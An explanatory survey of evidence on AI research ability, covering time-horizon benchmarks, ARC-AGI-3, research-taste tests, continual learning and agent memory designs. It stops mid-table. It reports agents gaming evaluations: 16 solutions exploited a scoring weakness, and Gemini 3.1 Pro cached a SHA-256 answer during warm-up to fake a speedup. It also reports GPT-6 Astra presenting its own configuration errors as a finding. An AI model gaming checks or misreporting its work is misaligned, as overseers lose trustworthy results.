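The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. Taking failed human attempts into account, however, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people gave up on it. If the people METR hired were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as such people differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. The November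 figure of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

Other corrections lower the estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting errors in the task lengths might cut the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires have never seen the task before. A task it rates at two hours is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

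An extra hour of human work doesn't always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons before 2025 may have come from models moving through this easier range. That can't explain the growth since then, because the best models were already past it.

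A more serious question is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score most of them. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. New code can pass its tests, for instance, but a colleague might still reject it because nobody else could maintain it.

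Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the gap between benchmark horizons and horizons on real work is enormous. He compared the horizons that forecasters infer from general benchmark scores with figures that Google and OpenAI published about the use of AI in their own work. For the best models at the start of September, the benchmark scores implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than forecasters' extrapolations predicted.

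Part of this gap comes from the inference, not from METR's measurements. In November METR found a horizon of 27 hours at a 50% success rate, so its 80% horizon must be shorter. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible requests, an objection Naam discusses. If one real request in six is impossible as stated, an agent has to complete 96% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. METR's tasks have all been tested, so few are impossible. These two points could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it, because METR's own results fall so much when people judge the work. For AI R&D, the 27-hour horizon is best read as what an agent can do once somebody has turned the work into a clear task with a definite test of success.

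### Using a computer through the screen

METR's agents mostly type commands, but much office software offers only windows and buttons, so an agent may need to read the screen and move a mouse. The best-known test of this is OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, and a script inspects the computer afterwards to see whether the agent succeeded. People completed 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. The human figure comes from the original version, so the two aren't exactly comparable, but the large gap between people and models has closed.

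Most OSWorld tasks take a person only a few minutes, so the scores show that agents can now operate a screen well enough for short jobs, but not whether they can organise a long one.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize organisation, tests planning more directly. The player gets no instructions, so it has to work out what each control does and what counts as winning, then plan a series of moves to get there. People can solve all of the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with them, so trying everything at random gets a very low score.

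Earlier in 2026 the best models scored almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' written reasoning to see where they went wrong. Sometimes a model abandoned a correct idea about a game, and at other times it stuck with a wrong one. A model could also correctly identify what one action did but draw the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. The compounding-error formula leaves out these failures to revise a plan at the right moment.

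OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's tools to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense the record when it gets long.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
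|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With notes only, increasing the reasoning effort from low to maximum raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7%. Preserving the earlier reasoning helped far more. In the harness that did so, the model scored 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to none. The weights were the same throughout, so much of what looked like weak planning was a memory problem, caused by the loss of earlier thinking. Extra reasoning made up for some of that loss without raising the cost. With notes only, the maximum-effort run was the cheapest, at about $26,000, while the run with no reasoning effort cost nearly $50,000. Every run that preserved the earlier reasoning was cheaper still, at between $17,000 and $24,000.

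At maximum effort, with its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Once models understood how a game worked, they generally played about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI, because it assumed that models would need much more exploration even in the games they could solve. The people in the comparison were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles.

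ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict where the patrols would move, and compare its predictions with what actually happened. The last program automatically caught wrong ideas about the game, which the models in the 160 earlier games often failed to notice. In this case, a strong reasoner worked around a weakness in planning by turning its plan into code that it could check.

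The games are much tidier than research. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, so a failed prediction means the player has misunderstood something, whereas in an experiment it may only mean that the result was noisy. Each game also has a fixed goal, and a player who has found it never needs to ask whether it is still worth pursuing. The agent with ten days of computer time should have asked that about its own goal on the fourth day.

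## Judgement about what to research

The agent with ten days of computer time could have finished its comparison by planning better, but someone else had already used research judgement to decide that the comparison deserved ten days. Research judgement means choosing which goals to pursue. A team can see afterwards whether a plan met its goal, but the goal itself may have been a poor choice. For example, a team can plan and carry out a flawless comparison of two methods that nobody will be using in six months.

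Planning and judgement overlap within a project, because a researcher with a fixed goal still has to choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems have recently beaten experts at designing experiments, at least on small, well-defined problems. There is less evidence on how well they pick problems, and most of it is less favourable. OpenAI classes only a small share of its agents' output as high-level planning.

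### Why judgement is hard to train

In the invented project about mathematics problems, the team picked one idea out of a dozen and spent three weeks on it. Suppose the company wanted to train a model to make that choice the way it trains models on mathematics. It can score eight attempts at a mathematics problem almost immediately, but it would have to carry out eight projects to score eight choices of project. If it carries out only one, it never learns what the others would have achieved.

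The scores would also be unreliable. A new method's two-point lead, for instance, may be luck, and a failed project gets the same score whether the idea was bad or the code had a bug. Some choices can't be scored, because no program can tell, for example, whether a new safety test will be useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as the reason reinforcement learning has improved coding and mathematics more than it has improved the choice of research directions.

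Researchers have therefore looked for a substitute for the missing score. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) used the rate at which a paper gathers citations to test whether models could predict which approaches would succeed. Citations are easy to count, but they take months to arrive and partly follow fashion. A model may also have read about a famous paper's success during training. Two tests from 2026 avoid that problem by having models judge research that nobody has done yet. One runs the experiments the model chooses, and the other compares the model's preferences with those of experts.

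### Choosing experiments for a set problem

Jaffe and Sherburn wanted to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from how well it writes code. In their test, TasteVal, the model being tested describes each experiment in words. A second agent, which always uses Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports the result. The model then designs the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight real tasks secret, but they published a similar one. In that task, the model has to select 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small language model trained on the selection predicts good-quality text as well as possible.

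For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and each had been paid to read up on the field beforehand. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

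$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{chip time the expert needed}}{\text{chip time the model needed}}$$

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123, including their pay. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

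The quality of the final solutions has improved much more slowly. Measured by the score at the end of the run, models' performance relative to the experts has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Models have therefore recently improved mainly at reaching a good solution sooner, and less at finding a better one.

The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

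To check for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the published literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published methods and 8% substantially changed one. With 40 hours on one chip, inventing something may not be worth the time.

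*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found almost as little novelty on a different set of tasks. The researchers gave seven models 36 pieces of working but deliberately poor software, with between 2 and 12 hours to improve each one and three attempts at every task. Among each model's best attempts at each task, 252 in all, the researchers counted three novel approaches. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things in it were moving. Another 16 solutions exploited a weakness in the scoring.

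They also scored three parts of the research process from 0 to 1:

| Part of the process | Range across the seven models | Average on model-development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directions that quickly lead to a good result | 0.47–0.61 | |
| Making changes that run correctly | 0.88–0.97 | 0.985 |
| Keeping improvements and recovering from setbacks | 0.77–0.93 | 0.743 |

The three scales measure different things, so a 0.6 for directions isn't necessarily worse than a 0.9 for running code. But the models differed least in whether their changes ran, and more in what they tried and how they used the results. On the model-development tasks, the closest to AI R&D, agents almost always produced something that ran but had the most trouble keeping their progress. Li and colleagues tested models available in June and July 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These are older than the best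 models in TasteVal.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced these faults more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. The agents didn't have to decide which faults mattered, and they could measure whether a method had worked.

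### Judging work without a score

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested an earlier decision, made before anyone has run an experiment. They showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The test has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, and the right answer is the one that experienced researchers preferred. Those researchers agreed very little at first, so Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the researchers' strong preferences. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would match the preferred answer only 77% of the time.

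The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. More thinking seemed to help, since the same model scored only 48% at its lowest reasoning effort. But with 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so 60% is at the edge of what guessing could produce.

Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two newer models scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower. The test is too small to show that models have become worse, but its results show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in TasteVal.

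In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had made much effort. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable used little text to think and couldn't search the web. More basically, TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would also disagree with them and score low. Someone would have to carry out the proposals to find out who was right.

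METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks in which people judged the finished work. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reported. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described a similar pattern inside AI companies. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security holes, but they were significantly weaker when a task needed strategic judgement.

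Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which includes planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, so the score doesn't mean that AI did 65% of the job. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

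A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have helped much. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

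### Whether feedback explains the difference

Models beat experts at choosing experiments but can barely choose between two proposals, if they can at all. One explanation is that they do well when a quick, clear score shows them whether they are making progress. The tests fit this pattern, but they also differ in who decided what counted as good:

| Test | Could the model work towards a score? | Who or what judged the result | How AI did |
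|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Yes | A program | Best model beat the best experts |
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues | Yes | Measurements of each fault | Best methods beat researchers' ideas |
| TASTE | No | Researchers' preferences | Worse than researchers |
| METR's evaluation designs | No | METR's researchers | None useful |
| Epoch AI's work tasks | Mostly no | Epoch AI's staff | Below the employee standard |

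AI did well when its work was scored by a measurement and badly when it was judged by people. Perhaps people notice faults that the measurement misses, or perhaps they undervalue good work that differs from their own. Either could produce this pattern even if feedback made no difference.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. They made versions of four of their tasks in which the model never saw a score or learned how the scoring worked. A program still scored the final result, so human opinion played no part. Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Losing the score roughly halved their efficiency, as the feedback explanation predicts. With only four tasks, however, neither drop was statistically significant.

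The drop is also too small to explain everything. Opus 5.0 was about half as efficient as experts who could see their scores, and the experts would presumably have done worse without those scores. In almost every run, both models responded to the hidden scores by building their own test. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. A good researcher with no clear measure of success would also build a test, and Opus 5.0 was better at this than Opus 4.5.

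If models depend on feedback, they should be worse at predicting results than at responding to them. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by asking models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. They measured each error relative to how much the score had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score gave an error of 0.61. Random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible, and the best models were about halfway between these two figures. The error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. On that trend, models would close 90% of the gap in October 2030. Such slow progress, alongside a compute multiplier that doubles every three months, suggests that much of the recent gain came from using results better. However, a small improvement in prediction could also save many experiments.

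Quick feedback isn't always enough, however. In one of Epoch AI's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It could see the failures straight away, but reported them as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake in interpreting feedback when it accepted an improvement without repeating the run. A researcher has to check whether the measurement was sound, as well as which experiment scored better.

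The feedback explanation is therefore partly right. Feedback helps models choose the next experiment, but they are less reliable at deciding what to measure and when to distrust the result. TASTE and METR's tasks depend almost entirely on those decisions.

### Whether cheap experiments can replace judgement

Judgement about which ideas to test matters more when experiments are expensive. If they are cheap enough, a team can try every idea. Suppose one idea in ten works. A team that picks at random needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of at least one success. A team with better judgement, whose picks work three times in ten, needs only seven. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price that Jaffe and Sherburn used, saving those 15 tries is worth less than $40 if each takes an hour on one chip, but $1.8 million if each takes two days on 1,000 chips.

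Small improvements are expensive to test even when each run is cheap, because results vary by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of σ, and a team runs each of two methods *r* times, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/r}$. For a true gain of *d* to be twice that error, the team needs

$$r=8\left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each method. With σ at one percentage point, a gain of two points takes two runs of each method, a gain of one point takes eight, and a gain of half a point takes 32. As researchers use up the large improvements, each new one costs more to confirm, however quickly AI writes the code.

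Trying more ideas also produces more false successes. If a team tries 100 useless ideas once each, with the same one-point variation, the luckiest will typically look about 2.5 points better than it is. A model that rarely repeats its experiments would probably adopt that idea and build on it. The team can avoid this by testing the most promising ideas again, but retesting takes some of the computing power it had hoped to use in place of judgement.

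More chips don't shorten a sequence of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra time lets a researcher learn from results more often, whereas extra chips only let them run more experiments at once. Running a hundred experiments in parallel is a good way to choose among a hundred known settings, but it is less useful when the result of one experiment would have shown that the next was pointless.

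Thinking can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It reached the same scores with 1.38 times the efficiency but cost 53% more, and the confidence interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no gain. The model read more widely, wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and listed in advance what would make it stop an experiment. Good researchers have these habits, and the model adopted them without new training. This supports the reasoning-first view somewhat, at least for choosing experiments.

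Running more experiments will not reveal that a team is measuring the wrong thing. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to speed up SHA-256, a standard calculation that produces a short fingerprint of a file. The agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, calculated the answer during the warm-up, stored it, and returned it when the timed test began. The score rose sharply, but the calculation was no faster, and somebody had to look at the solution to recognise that it was worthless. More attempts at the same task would have given the agent more chances to find tricks like this.

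Jaffe and Sherburn also define taste so that doubling a researcher's taste has the same effect as doubling the chips available for experiments. In the simple model of labour and compute, better taste therefore eases the shortage that extra labour can't fix. To see what their results would mean for forecasts, they put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Project's model, using Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates for the other inputs. This raised from 51% to 88% the chance that improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

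They call these naive extrapolations, not forecasts. One assumption is that models will improve at picking problems as fast as they have at choosing experiments, but the results from TASTE do not support this. Another is that experiments on one chip, with a reliable score within minutes, are a good guide to research at a leading company. They also tried their figures in an economic model of AI research. If AI ran the whole laboratory, progress in algorithms sustained itself across most of the plausible range. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. In that model, a continuing need for people to choose the problems could be enough to prevent self-sustaining progress.

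## Memory and learning from experience

People learn to choose experiments mostly by running them. An AI agent can run a thousand experiments in a week, but it loses what it learned unless something stores it. Engineers have four ways of storing it, all called memory, which differ in the resources they need and the ways they fail.

### Four things called memory

Suppose an agent spends two hours on an error and finds that the company's code contains two programs for loading data, and that only the newer one works. This discovery stays in the context window until the session ends, when it is lost. Until then, the model can use it immediately and combine it with everything else in the window. But the harness sends the whole window back to the model at every step, so each step costs more as the session grows, even though OpenAI and Anthropic charge only about a tenth of the usual price for text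 the model has already processed. Models also tend to become less accurate as the window fills, which engineers call context rot.

The agent can instead write it in a notes file to read in the next session. Notes take up almost no storage, and a person can check and correct them. They fail when the writer leaves out something that later matters, as the forgetful researcher did with Tuesday's slow run. They also go out of date. If a colleague repairs the older program next month, the notes will still contain the warning against using it.

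An agent with ten thousand notes cannot read them all before starting work, so it has to retrieve the relevant ones from a store. A common method turns each note into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The harness does the same with the current task and puts, say, the ten closest notes into the context window. The store can grow almost without limit while each step still takes little computation. But if an agent's scores are slightly too low and the note it needs is about loading data, it has no reason to search for that topic, and a search for "low scores" may not find the note.

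The company can also train the model further on records of the agent's work, so that the discovery changes the weights. The model then avoids the older program without reading anything, and it may pick up skills nobody can put into words, such as judging which experiments will fail. This is the most expensive kind of memory because it takes training examples, chips and tests to check that nothing else got worse. Engineers also can't simply delete a mistake from the weights as they can from a file. If the knowledge belongs to one customer, that customer needs its own version of the weights.

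### Why new training erases old skills

Training a model on new tasks can damage what it learned from earlier ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025, *Introducing Nested Learning*).

A model with a single weight, *w*, can show the problem. Suppose its error on an old task is $(w-1)^2$, so training on this task sets *w* to 1 and the error to 0. On a new task, its error is $(w-3)^2$. If the company then trains the model only on the new task, *w* moves to 3 and the old error rises from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks together would set *w* to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A model with two weights could use a separate weight for each task if it could distinguish between them.

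Real models have billions of weights, but each weight contributes to many skills. A small training step on new data changes the error on old data by roughly

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

where η is the size of the step and each ∇*L* lists how fast that error changes with each weight. If the changes that help the new task mostly hurt the old one, the product of the two lists is negative and the old error goes up. Nothing in the training corrects this, because the program measures only the new error.

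The toy model also illustrates the main remedies. A company can mix old examples with the new ones, but repeating much of pretraining for every update would cost far too much. It can limit changes to the weights that matter most for old skills, which leaves less room for new ones. Or it can add weights, so that new knowledge doesn't have to overwrite old knowledge.

### Whether models can learn on the job

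In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, its host Dwarkesh Patel argued that models are hard to use as employees mainly because they don't improve with practice. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they didn't get better. A human editor might start out worse but would notice small things, learn what the audience likes and keep improving for months.

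Patel compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone only in writing. A student tries once and makes a mistake, so the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads this and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the instructions became.

Patel acknowledged that models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs of correction, but none of this carried over to the next session. Summarising the session helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard to find together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

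Patel (2025) applied the argument to AI research in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Some people expect companies to automate research first and then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from experience. Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century. He also argued that companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if models were about to learn such things on the job.

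That last inference is weak, because companies have customers who want models that can use Excel now, and it is cheaper to train one model in a common tool than to have every copy learn it separately. Patel accepted the point about cost for common tools but not for knowledge specific to one workplace. He described a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, and that such a programme would have to be rebuilt for the next laboratory's slides.

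Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, answered the June essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought Patel wanted AI to learn as people do, when it only had to achieve the same results. He considered this an engineering problem, because nobody had yet given a model all the relevant information about their job in a form it could use. An AI model estimated that everything Lambert had published in the newsletter would come to about 500,000 tokens, which would already fit in some models' context windows, but he had never tried giving it all to one. He expected models to handle such information better in 2026, and to use it so well in 2027 that they would seem to adapt quickly. He argued that with more context, better retrieval and stronger reasoning, the results would look the same as continual learning.

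Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further than Patel. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about the company the two founded, he said, "All learning is continual." He thinks a mind that stops learning when training ends is the odd case, and that learning on the job needs no special name. He and Javed argue that the world is so much more complicated than any system in it that whatever a system knows is an approximation that needs constant updating. If they are right, Lambert's systems would still lack something, because the model that reads the context never changes. Sutton thinks language models are about a quarter of intelligence.

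Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The published algorithm addresses a different problem, the loss of a network's ability to learn new things, by repeatedly resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. The cure would have to work in that system, which they have not yet built.

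### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model may do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To measure the learning separately, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice on the same tasks. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts each task afresh. Their measure of gain is

$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{experience}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

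where each *r* is an average score. In one of the six subjects, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with badly named tables. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of these that it doesn't need. If it saves 40% of them when starting afresh and 55% with experience, its gain is 0.15 divided by 0.60, or 25%. Halfway through, the owners of the database rename the tables and change some formats, so the agent also has to unlearn things.

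The best system in June 2026 was also the simplest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its entire history left in the context window, which gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, and its final scores were much lower because it also started with lower scores. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more than any other system tested, at about $63 per run.

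This fits Lambert's view, since more context worked better than specialised memory systems. But the gain was only a quarter of the possible improvement, and the failures were the kind Patel complained about. Agents held on to mistaken first impressions even after feedback that their answers were wrong, and they put too much weight on the most recent tasks. Even a perfect learner would probably score below 100%, because it couldn't know an unfamiliar database before its first query. All the models tested now have successors.

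Other tests use the same or a similar comparison. AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues, arranges tasks in coding, research and language reasoning so that some build on earlier ones. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has five series of 100 tasks, during which the agent can build up a library of skills. It subtracts the agent's score on separate tasks from its score on the series. In October *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) reported results on 120 five-level sets of workplace assignments from 89 professions. The best system completed 47.67% of the levels. Feedback and a second submission raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from the second try alone.

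In the test closest to AI R&D, Qin, Deng and colleagues (*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, 2026) had five agents work through series of related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use from different sensors. The agents had 30 minutes for each problem. One version of each agent kept its conversation, code and results from earlier problems, and the other started with an empty folder.

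Experience made all five agents faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the experienced versions led the fresh ones by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and three of the five experienced agents had fallen behind their fresh versions. Claude Opus 5 finished 0.9 points lower with experience than without it.

Much of the early lead probably came from spending less time on preparation. An agent scores zero until it submits a working solution, and with experience Kimi K3 submitted its first one 9.2 minutes sooner. If that solution scored about 80 points, roughly what the fresh agents reached by the end, submitting it 9.2 minutes sooner would add about 25 points to the average over the 30-minute period. Kimi K3's measured gain on that average was 21.3 points, so the agents may mostly have reused code and procedures and learned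 little about how to find better solutions.

Qin and colleagues also tried giving agents only the written insights from earlier problems. Relevant insights changed where the agents started and what they tried, but didn't consistently improve the final result. Keeping knowledge and using it well seem to be different abilities, and better storage helps only with keeping it. However, these half-hour problems are very different from the job of Patel's editor, who gets better over six months.

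### Google's sleep framework

Google researchers have tried to move a model's recent experience into its weights without erasing what is already there. Google Research presented the method in *The sleep framework* (October 2026). Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues give the details in *Language Models Need Sleep* (June 2026), where they compare an ordinary language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

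Their design adds stages between the short-lived context window and the fixed weights. Some blocks of weights change often and others rarely. In one of their examples, a block updates ten times for each update of the next. The faster block picks up recent material but soon overwrites it, so the model regularly stops taking in new text and "sleeps" while a program copies the material to the slower block:

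1. The program works out the faster block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small group of new weights to the slower block.
3. It builds a trial version of the model that has both the update and the new weights. It then trains only the new weights, until the trial version responds as the current model does. The training text comes from the two versions themselves.
4. It applies the update, clears the temporary weights in the faster block and switches on the new ones in the slower block.

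The old weights in the slower block stay frozen, so the new knowledge can't overwrite them. In the toy example, this is like adding a second weight instead of changing *w* from 1 to 3.

In the second half of sleep, called dreaming, the model writes practice material about what it has recently read. The program trains a separate copy of the model on a piece of this material and rewards the model if the copy then does better on a test. Over time the model learns to write more useful practice material.

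Behrouz and colleagues tested dreaming by having a model read a passage and later answer questions without it:

| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary further training | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written material | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, with four speeds of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

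Most of the improvement comes from the self-written material, which SEAL already used. The better evidence for copying memories between blocks comes from a test with two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, that were not in the model's pretraining. When the model learned both through its context window, one after the other, it lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of sleep, it translated nearly as well as when it learned each language alone.

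The language models in these tests had at most eight billion weights, far fewer than the models that do research. After studying a passage, the best version answered fewer than half the questions about it. The method also requires more weights as the model learns. The blocks that keep memories longest adapt most slowly, and when Behrouz and colleagues made the most stable block change more often, it retained less.

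### Keeping the state of a project in files

Research agents in 2026 have mostly relied on records rather than changes to their weights. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes AiScientist, a team of agents built around such records. A coordinating agent calls on specialists to read a research paper, plan the work, write code or run experiments. The specialists coordinate through shared files. They can add to the experiment logs but can't change existing entries, while plans and reports have a current version and a history. The coordinator sees only short summaries and a map of the files, and each specialist opens the files its job requires.

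With one chip and 24 hours per task, AiScientist earned a medal-level score in 82% of a set of past machine-learning competitions. This fell to 50% when its designers removed the files its agents shared. Without the files, the system still produced working entries almost as often, so they mattered mainly for later improvements, when an agent needs to know what others have tried and why it failed. On a test of reproducing published papers, removing the files lowered the score by 6.4 points out of 100.

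The comparison probably exaggerates how much other agents would gain from files. AiScientist's specialists use the shared files to pass information to each other, so removing the files disrupts teamwork as well as memory. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, a single agent working in one long session, won medals in 68% of the competitions.

In November, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, made a cleaner comparison by changing one part of an agent's memory at a time. The agent made 50 or 100 attempts at each task, either entering a machine-learning competition or speeding up a program for graphics chips, and saw its score after each attempt. The basic version kept as many recent attempts as would fit in a window of 32,000 tokens, along with a library of short lessons it had written for itself. Averaged over three models and both kinds of task, the changes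 had these effects:

| Change | What the agent keeps | Average improvement |
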